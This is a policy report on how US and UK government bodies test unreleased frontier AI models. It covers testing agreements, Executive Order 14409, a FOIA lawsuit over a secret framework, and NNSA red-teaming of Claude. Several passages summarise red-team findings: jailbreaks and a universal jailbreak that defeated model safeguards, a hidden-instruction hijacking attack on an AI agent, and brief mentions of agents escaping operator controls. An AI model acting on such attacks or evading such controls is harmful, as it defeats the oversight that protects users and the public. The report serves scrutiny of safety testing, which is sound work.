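# Independence of AI safety researchers who share confidential pre-deployment access with government bodies

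## Who gives governments unreleased AI models, and what would make them independent?

Pre-deployment access is access to an AI model, or to non-public information about it, before the model is released. Developers, the companies that train the most capable ("frontier") models, decide who gets this access. They now give it to government bodies in the United States and the United Kingdom, mostly under voluntary agreements. Officials want to know in advance whether a new model could help someone break into computer networks or make a biological or chemical weapon. In May 2026, the US standards agency, NIST, reported more than 40 completed American evaluations in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, including some of models that were still unreleased.

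Most results of pre-deployment tests stay private. Many of the researchers involved work for organisations known for candour about AI risk. When critics ask whether confidential work with governments has compromised them, these researchers often point to what they publish. The strength of that answer depends on who the parties are, what happens in a test, and what "independent" means, a word people in this field use loosely.

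### Developers and evaluators

The phrase "safety lab" covers any organisation that presents AI safety research as a central purpose, but these organisations have different roles. Anthropic, for example, develops the Claude models. Axios reported in *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026) that in April 2026 Anthropic was holding back Mythos Preview because of its hacking capabilities, while the National Security Agency and the Commerce Department's testing institute already had access. A developer in this position is handing over its own product, so it has a financial stake in what the testers conclude, and it knows the model far better than they do.

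METR and Apollo Research are independent evaluators that test other organisations' models, sometimes for a government body and sometimes alongside one. For example, Apollo and the UK's testing institute each had less than a week to examine Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, according to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). Independent evaluators have no models to sell, but they cannot start testing until a developer gives them access.

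People worry that a developer will play down bad news about its product, or adjust its research to suit a government that is also a customer. They worry that an evaluator will be lenient with a developer or an agency to get invited back.

### The government bodies

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is a civilian body inside NIST, part of the Department of Commerce. It succeeded the US AI Safety Institute. NIST now lists it as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), the name it took in autumn 2026. Its mandate is to sign voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators and to lead unclassified evaluations of national security risks.

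The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, is also a civilian body and is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Its annual budget is about eight times CAISI's $10 million, according to *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White House* (Associated Press, 2026).

The National Security Agency (NSA) is an intelligence agency within the Department of Defense that also defends government networks. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, gave it a central role in model testing. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the NSA's director uses a classified benchmark of cyber capability to decide which models are "covered frontier models". Developers may then offer the government up to 30 days of early access to those models, but another law firm, Davis Wright Tremaine (2026),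 interprets the order as not requiring them to.

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the Department of Energy, is responsible for the nuclear weapons stockpile. It has civilian leadership, but it works on weapons and much of its knowledge is classified, so it too belongs with the security state. That knowledge is the reason to involve it, because a private lab has no lawful way to check a model's answers against real weapon designs.

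A developer that signs an agreement with a civilian institute may also be giving intelligence staff access to its models. Evaluators from across government may take part in CAISI's tests, and its agreements allow for testing in classified environments. In Britain, the NSA's counterparts have said that they have access to Mythos through UK AISI, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). US spy agencies and the Commerce Department were at odds over who should evaluate models, according to a Washington Post report relayed in May 2026 by Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role in voluntary AI model testing* (2026). After the executive order was issued, the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told a conference, "We want access to all the models", according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (2026).

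### One test, from agreement to publication

Arrangements vary, but a typical test runs roughly as follows.

1. The developer and the tester sign an agreement on what the tester may see and what each side may disclose. The two parties know the terms. Outsiders usually know only that an agreement exists: Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, describe bespoke contracts whose terms the public rarely sees.

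2. The developer opens access, often through an interface that keeps the model on its own servers. Developers frequently supply CAISI with a reduced-safeguard model, a version without some or all of the usual refusals and filters. A model that declines every question about nerve agents reveals little about what it could explain. UK AISI, in the AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, asks for such a version beside the one that customers will get, along with the ability to switch safeguards on and off and to train the model further. At this point the developer knows the training data, its own test results and the planned release date. The tester knows what the developer has chosen to tell it, and often cannot verify that. Inside UK AISI, access depends on named need-to-know lists, and staff use one code name for the company and another for the exercise.

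3. The tester runs its tests. UK AISI's early scheme began with automated tests that took a few days. A worrying result led to one or two weeks of manual work, and then if necessary to several weeks of attack by specialists. Actual windows are often shorter than that scheme would need, and shorter than the 20 business days that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats as appropriate for most model evaluations. The tester knows its own questions. The developer can learn them too if it logs the traffic, which is why UK AISI wants guarantees that it will not.

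4. The tester writes a private report. UK AISI's practice is to report to the developer before release. Under the executive order the information may stop short of the developer: Breaking Defense (2026) notes that companies may or may not hear the result of the NSA's classified assessment, "as appropriate". An agency can thus end up knowing something about a model that its maker does not know.

5. The developer responds. It may strengthen a safeguard, dispute a finding, delay the launch or do nothing, and it alone has the full record of which. The tester finds out by testing again or by asking. Charnock and colleagues add that a model can change so much during a long testing window that the version on sale is no longer the version that anyone tested.

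6. The developer releases the model, or decides against it. The testers' approval is not a condition. UK AISI considers the science too young for its results to serve as a certificate of safety, and the executive order disclaims any licensing power, as the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) points out. The government has other levers, though. The Congressional Research Service, in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), mentions that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities. If a model never ships, the public may never learn that anyone tested it.

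7. Somebody may publish a summary. It can be a few paragraphs in the system card (the developer's own report on a model's capabilities, tests and safeguards), or a separate report by the tester. Readers then know what the other parties were willing or permitted to show them. They can rarely tell whether someone softened or left out a bad result, as Brundage and colleagues observe. This is the opening for selective disclosure, in which every published statement is true and the overall picture is still misleading.

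The public knows the least at each of these steps. The developer and the government body are harder to rank, because each has information the other lacks. An independent evaluator working alongside a government body may see neither the developer's internal results nor the agency's. OpenAI once gave METR an attestation that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal ones. Such an attestation is better than nothing, but the evaluator still has to take the developer's word for it.

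### Independent of whom?

UK AISI counts evaluations by governments among "independent evaluations", and it attributes their legitimacy partly to an absence of conflicts of interest. That makes sense if evaluators only need to be independent of the developer. Brundage and colleagues are stricter and require auditors to be free of both commercial and political influence. They want auditors to disclose financial relationships, to set their own criteria instead of validating a company's, and to observe waiting periods when moving between industry and audit jobs in either direction. Some of the paper's authors work at METR and Apollo Research, which stand to gain from a larger market for audits. But the criteria would bind those organisations too, and they are specific enough for an outsider to apply.

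These criteria and control of access give five questions, each to be answered separately for the developer and the state.

| What to check | Independent of the developer if | Independent of the state if |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays | the tester's income does not depend on the company whose model it tests | no agency can cut the tester's budget over an unwelcome finding |
| Who controls access | the developer cannot shut the tester out after a bad report | no agency can end the work by withdrawing a clearance or a contract |
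| Who chooses the questions | the tester sets the tests and the pass marks | the tester may study risks outside the agency's priorities |
| Who controls publication | the developer may correct errors and protect trade secrets, but cannot block conclusions | officials cannot hold back unclassified findings |
| Where staff come from and go next | a waiting period separates jobs at the developer from jobs at the tester | a waiting period separates government posts from jobs at the tester |

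An arrangement can do well in one column and badly in the other. The NSA's benchmark is hard for a developer to influence because the developer cannot see it, but that secrecy also means nobody outside government can tell whether the agency applies it fairly. Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, complained that a company can decline to hand over its model but cannot contest the designation.

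By contrast, leading American developers agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31 under a voluntary accord they signed at the White House in September 2026, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Such an auditor need not answer to a government agency, but it works for the company it audits. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have also been promoting evaluation firms, but the companies can limit those firms' access and dispense with their evaluations, according to the Associated Press.

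CAISI shows how a tester's independence from government can affect its independence from developers. It is publicly funded, which on paper protects it from developers. But officials hired and then fired a director within days in April 2026, the replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since. In October, Reuters relayed a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House (*US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, 2026). A month later, two former officials told the Associated Press anonymously that the White House had asked CAISI staff to report informally to one of its offices. The evidence for that last step is thin, and some people welcome the change because it could bring more prominence and money. Critics fear that political control will lead to findings being altered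 or muted *in deference to the tech industry*, which would leave CAISI less independent of both government and developers.

### Three kinds of secrecy

Outsiders could check some of the table using contracts, accounts and staff lists, but not the judgements themselves, because much of the work is secret for various reasons.

Commercial confidentiality protects the developer by keeping its methods, launch dates and filter weaknesses secret. It usually rests on a nondisclosure agreement, which limits what the tester may say, and sometimes also on publication review, which lets the developer read, delay, change or block a report before it appears. The developer can waive these restrictions at any time, so a lab that cites commercial confidentiality about its own model is choosing to withhold the information.

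Testers also withhold hazardous detail on their own judgement. A full transcript might include the name of a specific pathogen or a working method for bypassing a safeguard, and Charnock and colleagues recommend redacting such material where it is not core to the results. Testers who do this can normally still state the conclusion, and can say what kind of material they removed and why.

Classification is a legal restriction set by the state, and neither the developer nor the evaluator can lift it. Disclosing classified information can be a crime. Sometimes even the existence of a finding is classified, so a researcher may be unable to say that anything has been withheld.

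One test can involve all of these, and an outsider usually cannot tell which of them caused a gap in a system card. The difference matters when judging a lab, because a gap imposed by law is weaker evidence about the lab's character than one the lab could have filled.

Some official silence does not clearly fit any of the three. Senator Ted Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) cited reports that CAISI had been told to stop publishing its findings, and by November the Associated Press described it as having stopped. The White House finished its voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but had still not released it on September 10, according to CBS News in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Work that a developer or evaluator does with these bodies is subject to the same silence, even if the developer or evaluator is usually open.

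In this setting, safety labs offer their publications as evidence that their confidential work has not biased their judgement. A lab might drop a line of research that would embarrass an agency, or word a finding more gently than it would for an organisation it didn't work with, without falsifying anything or noticing the bias. Its publications are evidence of independence only to the extent that a lab with biased judgement would have published something visibly different.

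## What do the US agreements allow to be disclosed?

Neither the government nor the developers appear to have published any of the American testing agreements, so outsiders have to infer the terms from press releases, two joint reports from 2024, the companies' own accounts from 2025 and, since June 2026, the text of an executive order. The share of this material that comes from the testers has shrunk, even as the number of tests has grown.

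### The agreements of 2024 and the joint reports

In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor, signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI. According to NIST's announcement, the institute would receive major new models from both companies before and after public release, and would work with them on ways to evaluate and reduce risks. It also planned to suggest safety improvements to the companies, in collaboration with its British counterpart. NIST did not release the memoranda, and did not state in its announcement whether the institute would publish its findings or whether a company could review a report first.

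The American and British institutes published two joint reports. The first, in November 2024, was on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and covered biology, cyberattacks, software and AI development, and the strength of the model's safeguards. The second, in December, was on OpenAI's o1 and covered the same subjects except safeguards. Both gave scores and compared the model with named rivals and predecessors. For example, o1 solved 45 percent of the American institute's cyber challenges, against 35 percent for the best comparison model.

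According to the Sonnet report, the American testers tried publicly known jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals, and the built-in safeguards they tested failed in most cases. Whatever the memoranda said about publication, they did not prevent a government body from publishing criticism of a company whose cooperation it needs, at least in this case.

Both reports came out after the models went on sale, four weeks after in Sonnet's case, which was too late to help anyone decide whether to adopt the models at launch. The institutes cautioned that they had worked with limited time and resources and were not judging whether either model was safe to release. The reports included scores but left out the private exchanges between testers and developers, where any disagreement over a finding would have appeared.

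The next detailed accounts came in September 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic each published a post about their work with CAISI and UK AISI. OpenAI wrote that CAISI had found two previously unknown vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. An attacker could have combined them with a hijacking attack, in which instructions hidden in a web page or document redirect the agent. The attacker could then have controlled the systems the agent could reach in that session and impersonated the user on other websites. The attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day.

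Anthropic said it gave the government testers prototypes of its safeguards, versions of its models with and without protection, internal documentation, and live scores from its classifiers (the filters that screen for dangerous requests and answers). The testers found several ways to bypass the safeguards, including a universal jailbreak, which is a single method that works across many harmful requests. That jailbreak led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards instead of fixing only the one vulnerability.

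These posts are good evidence that government testing can improve a product, and they show that a developer was free to describe faults in its own model, at least after fixing them. They are much weaker evidence of how the companies generally treat government findings. Each company chose which findings to describe, and one that had ignored a warning would have had little reason to write about it. Outsiders have no full list of what the testers reported, so they cannot tell how representative the published examples are.

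### The renegotiated terms of May 2026

On May 5, 2026, NIST announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. In the same announcement, it said that CAISI had renegotiated its existing partnerships to align them with directives from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, and the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025. NIST did not explain which terms had changed, and the announcement does not include the text of any agreement, old or new.

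According to the announcement, the agreements are meant to support information-sharing, encourage voluntary product improvements, and give the government a clear understanding of AI capabilities and international competition. They cover testing before and after release. The announcement does not list informing the public as a purpose, and it does not specify who may publish results or who must approve them.

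Several arrangements NIST described make publication harder. Transcripts from models with reduced safeguards can be dangerous to release. Publishing these models' scores is less dangerous, but a developer may still dislike it because readers could assume the scores apply to the product customers get.

The agreements also allow classified testing, so an unclassified contract can produce classified findings. Neither the developer nor CAISI's staff could publish those findings on their own authority. When a developer signs an agreement, it cannot know which results it will be free to discuss.

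Testers from other agencies also give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security experts that CAISI convenes. The taskforce's founding members in November 2024 included the NSA and the Department of Energy's national laboratories. Agencies like these are used to keeping findings secret, and each additional one might object to a report.

NIST added that the drafters had left the agreements flexible enough to respond quickly to advances in AI. That is sensible, but it means the candour of the 2024 reports is not a reliable guide to what the parties would allow now.

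### More than 40 evaluations and a handful of reports

NIST reported more than 40 completed evaluations without listing the models, dates or developers. CAISI and its predecessor have published far fewer, including the two joint reports of 2024 on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. The best-known evaluations published under CAISI's own name are of Chinese models, first DeepSeek's in September 2025 and later Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking.

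The reports on Chinese models may not belong in the comparison. NIST gave its figure of 40 while describing what the agreements with developers make possible, and CAISI needed no agreement to test DeepSeek. The company had released its model weights, the numerical parameters that make a model work, so anyone could download and run them. If all 40 evaluations were done under agreements, the public has seen an even smaller fraction of them.

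American models appear in the DeepSeek report as the standard of comparison. CAISI found that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8 percent for the American reference models. The finding may well be right, but CAISI published figures on American safeguards in a comparison where they looked good, while most of its tests of unreleased American models stayed private. The 2024 report on Sonnet, which showed the model's safeguards failing, looks more like what an independent tester would publish.

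Innocent explanations could account for much of the gap. Some of the 40 may have been brief, or repeated tests of successive versions of one model, which would not each need a separate report. Reporting on models that were never released raises problems of commercial confidentiality. CAISI also has an explicit mandate to assess foreign systems. Still, because of the gap, the published reports cannot be treated as a fair sample of CAISI's work or of what it tells developers.

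By the summer of 2026 even this limited publishing had stopped. The Wall Street Journal reported that the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing reports on the capabilities of leading models, according to DIGITIMES's *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*. Senator Budd, a Republican, raised the reported instruction in a June 26 letter to Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. He noted in the letter, which his office released, that the instruction came soon after Executive Order 14409, and he argued that the country's public and private capacity to evaluate frontier models would matter more as every industry adopted them.

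The order contains no such instruction, and the administration does not seem to have explained it. The Associated Press reported that members of Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped. By then, OpenAI had urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions in November.

CAISI still publishes general guidance for developers. In October it released ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in which AI agents escape their operators' controls during training or testing. It developed them with the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. But it no longer publishes reports on how particular models performed, which could embarrass developers in a way that guidance would not.

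The centre's new name, CAISSI, appeared on that guidance. The centre was renamed after an executive order of September 29 directed the executive branch to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in its communications and non-statutory documents, as the law firm Crowell & Moring explains in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). This report uses the older name, CAISI, because it appears in most of the documents.

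### Executive Order 14409, clause by clause

The agreements with CAISI are contracts between an agency and a company. Executive Order 14409, whose text is public as the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), provided for a second route into the government. Section 3 gave the Treasury, the Department of Defense (through the NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security (through CISA) 60 days to build the system. They had to consult the Commerce Department (through NIST), among others. The section does not mention CAISI, which was meant to be the industry's main point of contact for testing.

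Clause (a) requires the agencies to develop a classified process for assessing the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and to set the threshold above which a model counts as a covered frontier model. The NSA director determines which models qualify, in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and, as appropriate, other defence officials. NIST, the civilian standards agency, has a consulting role in the section as a whole but is not on this list, so it has no guaranteed say in which models are designated.

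Clause (a) also contains the section's only provision for passing on results, under which officials are to share the assessments with "AI developers and researchers as appropriate". The order does not define "appropriate", set a deadline or provide for appeals. Under Section 5, nobody can enforce the order against the government in court, so a developer cannot use it to find out how the NSA rated its model.

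The word "researchers" is more promising because it is broad enough to include independent evaluators such as METR, so officials could share an assessment with evaluators who have no stake in the model's sales. But the order does not require officials to do so, and the evaluators might be unable to disclose what they learned.

Clause (b) describes the voluntary framework. The first of its three parts lets a developer ask the government whether a model still under development meets the definition. Breaking Defense points out that the voluntary element is limited, because the order directs the NSA to run its benchmarking whether or not companies want to take part.

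Under the second part, which covers access, a developer may give the government a covered frontier model "for a period of up to 30 days", subject to appropriate requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. These conditions attach to the government's access, so they most naturally read as protecting the developer from leaks and misuse by officials. The clause does not forbid a developer to announce that it took part or to describe what it was told, but it does not protect a developer that wants to do so either. The details would have to be in the framework or in individual agreements, which are not public.

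The executive order counts the 30 days of government access back from the date on which the developer plans to release the model "to other trusted partners", meaning organisations that get it before everyone else. The Congressional Research Service reads the order the same way. Press reports often get this wrong. JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* (2026) counts back from release to the public, and Breaking Defense counts back from "publication". If a developer plans to give a model to selected banks and utilities on March 1 and to the public on April 1, the government could have it from January 30 under the order, but only from March 2 on the press reading.

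The difference matters to independent evaluators. "Other trusted partners" implies that the government is itself a trusted partner and gets access first. Under the third part of clause (b), the developer and the government together select the other partners. The stated purposes are to promote secure innovation and to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. A power company fits those purposes better than a critic of the developer does. An evaluator could still get access through a separate arrangement, since the order does not say that the government's access must be exclusive. But if the framework restricts such arrangements, an evaluator would depend on the goodwill of both officials and the company.

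Clause (c) disclaims any licensing power. Section 3 neither requires anyone to publish a finding nor forbids publishing an unclassified one. The order leaves publication decisions to the agencies.

At least one senior official, Tim Kosiba, wants the NSA to have access to all models, which goes well beyond the order's voluntary scheme for models above a threshold. A practical argument for this is that an agency cannot tell whether a model crosses the threshold without examining it. But wider access would put more of the testing under the agency with the least practice in explaining itself to the public.

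### The framework that officials will not publish

The agencies finished the framework on time, by August 1. The White House then declined to disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start to use it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). An unnamed White House official told Axios that things might be unclassified, but "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The official did not claim that the document was secret by law. According to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations*, the White House has also argued that parts of the evaluations need to stay secret and that national security tests could contain classified information.

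The second argument is reasonable for the tests. Publishing the NSA's benchmark would let developers train their models to score well or badly on it, and might reveal which weaknesses in computer networks the agency considers most serious. The argument is less convincing for the rules of participation, because a company can know how long a review lasts, who may attend it and what the company may say afterwards without learning any of the test questions.

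*Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026), a court filing by the nonprofit Protect Democracy, summarises Axios's reporting on some of the rules, which have leaked. People briefed on White House meetings said that the framework covers closed-source systems with advanced capabilities that could threaten national security, but does not clearly define either standard. It excludes open-source models. During a 30-day review, the model would be kept in a high-security environment where every access is logged, and the developer's own employees would face restrictions on using it. Officials from several parts of the administration would carry out the review. The White House went through the framework with only selected companies on August 4.

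If these reports are accurate, the framework differs from the order, which defines a covered model by its cyber capability, makes no exception for open models, and doesn't mention locking out the developer's staff. Locking out staff could make theft less likely, but it could also keep the developer's safety researchers from studying their own model while officials study it. Without the framework's text, outsiders can't tell whether the restriction has exceptions for safety work.

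The secrecy has drawn criticism from both the right and the left. On the right, Budd wrote his letter about CAISI's reports, and Christopher Koopman complained that a company cannot contest its designation. On the left, Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, accused Trump of "completely failing to keep us safe from the dangers of AI", as TechRadar reported. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, told the Associated Press that the administration was treating model safety as a matter of national security that calls for executive discretion and secrecy. He thinks this pushes aside the risks to privacy, civil rights and consumers. Conservative critics worry about arbitrary power over companies, while liberal critics worry that the government is too lenient with them. Publishing the rules would help both groups check whether their concerns are justified.

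### The Protect Democracy lawsuit

On August 7, 2026, Protect Democracy, whose stated mission is to prevent a decline into authoritarian government, requested information about the framework under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). The act lets anyone request federal records and allows agencies to withhold them only under listed exemptions. The group sent requests to the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House science office, the Treasury and the part of the Commerce Department that handles export controls. It asked for the framework's text, its legal authority and the names of the companies involved. It asked for the same information about GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse set up under another section of the order to coordinate fixes for software vulnerabilities.

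By September 1 no agency had produced a record, so the group sued in the federal court in Washington (case number 1:26-cv-03064). In its motion, Protect Democracy (2026) asked the court to order expedited processing, an adequate search and production of the records as soon as practicable, and proposed September 30 as the deadline. The suit does not ask the court to strike down the framework or change how the government tests models.

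Protect Democracy argues in its supporting brief that the president's order never contemplated a classified framework. Clause (a) of the order calls for a classified benchmark, while clause (b), which creates the framework, does not mention classification. The group also cites the official's remark in August as a sign that the document was unclassified. Its reading of the order is fair, but it does not settle whether the framework is classified, because the government has general powers to classify information and does not need a new instruction each time. The text does show that the order did not require the secrecy, so somebody decided to impose it.

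In its brief, Protect Democracy argued mainly that a late answer would be of little use. FOIA entitles a group that mainly informs the public to expedited processing when there is an urgent need to tell people about government activity. Developers release new models every few weeks or months, and the framework's rules are applied to each model that passes through it before the public can examine those rules. Protect Democracy pointed to the agents that attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July, an incident that METR investigated and reported on publicly. It also cited an essay by Jake Taylor, whom it describes as CAISI's founding director, arguing that trusted and independent testing standards are worth whatever risk disclosure might bring.

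The brief says independent evaluators are among those who urgently need the records, and it cites the accompanying declarations for details. The group's case page, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026), lists six declarants: a lawyer at Protect Democracy, the head of the publication Tech Policy Press, a California state senator, two investors and the founder of a company that depends on frontier models. But none of them works for an established evaluator such as METR or Apollo Research.

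One of the investors, Griff Bohm, comes closest. His firm, Juniper Ventures, backs companies that measure and verify the safety of AI systems. He told the court that investors can price burdensome rules but not unknowable ones, and that withholding the text suppresses the private safety testing that officials say they want. The other investor, Tom Chavez, argued that secret rules favour established companies because start-ups have no "seats at undisclosed tables". The state senator, Josh Becker, complained that California was about to vote on AI standards that might clash with a federal framework the state's legislators could not read.

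Both investors have money at stake, but their claim about incentives is plausible. Testimony from evaluators would also have been useful, because they could have told the court whether the framework had changed their access to unreleased models. They may have been absent for ordinary reasons, such as lack of time or interest. But an organisation that needs the cooperation of developers and officials takes a risk when it testifies against secrecy, and outsiders cannot know whether that risk contributed to their absence.

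Protect Democracy and the government reached an agreement about the documents in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Protect Democracy narrowed its request in a joint filing on September 15. The government answered on October 30. It had found 30 records, totaling 60 pages, and withheld all of them in full.

Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) gives the fullest account of that answer. Bot Mutiny is a small site, but it worked from the government's letter and index of withheld records, and The Information independently reported the refusal. The index describes the following documents.

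| Withheld record | Date | Pages | Grounds claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | July 31, 2026 | 7 | national security; a separate secrecy statute; privileged government communications |
| Draft of an executive order on AI security, cited as the record of legal authority | May 24, 2026 | 7 | privileged government communications |
| 28 messages telling AI labs which trusted partners may have a covered model before release | June 25 to September 17, 2026 | 46 | national security; a separate secrecy statute; confidential commercial information |

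The national security exemption applies only to information that the government has properly classified. In the letter, officials warned that disclosure could be expected to cause "grave damage to national security". That appears to conflict with the official's remark in August. The official may have been speaking loosely, someone may have classified the framework later, or a few passages may refer to the classified benchmark. In the last case, the government would normally have to release the rest, but it maintains that no part of any record can be separated out and disclosed. That is a strong claim about a seven-page document whose contents officials had already discussed with companies.

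The earliest of the 28 messages is dated June 25, five weeks before the framework, so officials were already clearing partners for early access before the rules were final. Protect Democracy's brief cites a June 26 CNBC report, consistent with this timing, that OpenAI had agreed at the government's request to limit its new models to trusted partners. The government says it is withholding the names partly because they come from confidential customer lists that companies submitted. A developer could waive the confidentiality of its own list, but it could not lift the classification that the government claims for messages it had itself sent to private companies.

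A safety lab that takes part may hold a message listing whom the government approved for early access to its model, including whether an independent evaluator was approved. If the lab does not publish the message, readers cannot tell whether the law prevents publication or the lab prefers not to publish. The lab could at least state whether the government has told it that the message is classified, if it is allowed to disclose that.

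Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the government's grounds as of November 6, and there is no sign that the framework has been released since the October refusal. A judge could still order the release of some pages, or examine the records in private to test the claims of secrecy. Even if Protect Democracy won completely, the government would have to disclose only the rules, the partners' names and the legal basis, because the group did not ask for any test results.

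## What can a lab report when the findings are classified?

In April 2024, Anthropic began letting NNSA specialists test whether its Claude models could help someone develop a nuclear weapon. In August 2025, it announced a filter for dangerous nuclear conversations, built with the agency's help, and published the filter's test scores. The announcement did not include what the specialists had learned about Claude itself. A statute accounts for much of that omission, but not for everything else the announcement left out.

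### Information that is born secret

Information in the United States normally becomes classified when an official decides to classify it, as happened with the NSA's cyber benchmark. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 makes an exception for "restricted data", which it defines as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on the production of the nuclear material they need, and on the use of that material to produce energy, unless the government has removed it from the category. Restricted data is secret from the moment someone creates it, even if that person has never seen a government document.

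*AI "Born Secret"?*, by Zhang and Henderson of Princeton, explains how this doctrine could apply to language models and describes two cases in which the government applied it to private citizens. In 1976 a Princeton undergraduate, John Aristotle Phillips, designed a bomb on paper from public sources, and the government classified his work. Three years later, the Department of Energy sued *The Progressive*, a magazine, to stop an article on the hydrogen bomb that Howard Morland had written from interviews and public material. The government argued that the article was dangerous because it combined concepts that nobody had disclosed together before. The judge granted a preliminary injunction, with some apprehension. The case ended inconclusively, and the government has never tested this power in court again, so its limits are unsettled.

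A language model also combines material from public sources, so a transcript of Claude correctly answering a weapons question could be restricted data even if Claude was trained only on public documents. Anyone who communicates such data with reason to believe it will be used to injure the United States risks a fine or prison, and the attorney general can ask a court to block publication.

Government testing makes publication even harder, because an NNSA specialist who marks an answer right or wrong reveals something the government knows. A one-line statement on whether Claude gave meaningful help would reveal far less, but a company would be unwise to publish even that without the agency's agreement.

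The law also gives developers a reason to be less frank about nuclear risk. In the *Progressive* case, as Zhang and Henderson read it, once the government had shown that the information could do harm, the judge assumed that the publisher had "reason to believe" it could. They suggest that a court could assume the same of a developer, especially one that had already warned that its models might pose a nuclear risk. They quote one such warning, which Anthropic published in October 2024. A lab that speaks openly about nuclear risk may therefore be creating evidence against itself. It is hard to know how much this matters in practice, since the government has an interest in labs continuing to cooperate.

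### From red-teaming to a classifier

The partnership began with red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to get harmful output from a model. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI*, the company's main account of the project, says NNSA staff red-teamed Claude for a year in a secure environment. This fit government policy at the time. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) noted that President Biden had called on the Energy Department and other agencies in October 2024 to run AI safety tests in classified settings.

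The specialists then had to share what they had learned without revealing secrets. They drew up a list of risk indicators, meant to distinguish worrying conversations about weapons development from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. The NNSA wrote the list at a classification level that allowed it to be shared with Anthropic's team. The company did not say whether any of its staff also saw the detailed results of the red-teaming, so the people who built the safeguard may know only the indicators.

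Anthropic's policy and safeguards teams turned the list into a classifier for nuclear conversations. For privacy reasons, the company would not test the classifier on its customers' conversations, and the NNSA could not hand over classified material. So Anthropic used some example prompts from the NNSA to generate a larger synthetic set, and ran that set through the classifier. The NNSA checked whether the scores matched the expected labels, Anthropic refined the classifier in response, and they repeated the cycle.

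This was a sensible way to work around the secrecy, and it probably produced a better filter than Anthropic could have built alone. But the classifier identifies what a conversation is about, not whether Claude could give a correct and useful answer, which is what the red-teaming was meant to test. Even a perfect classifier score would not show how much Claude could help a weapons designer.

### How good is the classifier?

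The test set contained more than 300 synthetic prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk of nuclear weapons*. Anthropic reported that the classifier caught 94.8 percent of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the benign ones. Overall, 96.2 percent of its labels were correct.

Anthropic did not state what share of the test prompts were harmful, but we can also calculate it from these numbers. Since the classifier made no mistakes on benign prompts, all its errors were missed harmful prompts. It missed 5.2 percent of the harmful prompts, which amounted to 3.8 percent of the whole set, so about 73 percent of the prompts were harmful (3.8 divided by 5.2). In a set of 300, that means about 220 harmful prompts, of which the classifier missed 11 or 12, and only about 80 benign ones.

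Eighty prompts is a small sample for a claim of zero false positives. By the usual 95 percent standard, that result is compatible with a true false-positive rate of up to 3 or 4 percent. Such a rate would matter a great deal in use, because almost everyone who asks about nuclear subjects is harmless. Suppose ten out of 100,000 people who ask want to build a weapon. A classifier with a false-positive rate of 1 percent, which this test could easily have failed to detect, would flag about 1,000 innocent conversations to catch nine or ten dangerous ones.

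The detection rate has a different weakness, which is that the harmful prompts and the classifier both reflect one agency's idea of a dangerous conversation. Anthropic generated the prompts from the NNSA's examples and built the classifier from the NNSA's indicators. The score shows that the classifier recognises that kind of conversation, but it is much weaker evidence that the classifier would catch someone who disguises their purpose or spreads their questions over several weeks. Anthropic also did not say whether the final scores came from fresh prompts or from ones it had already used to refine the classifier. If it reused prompts, the scores would be too high.

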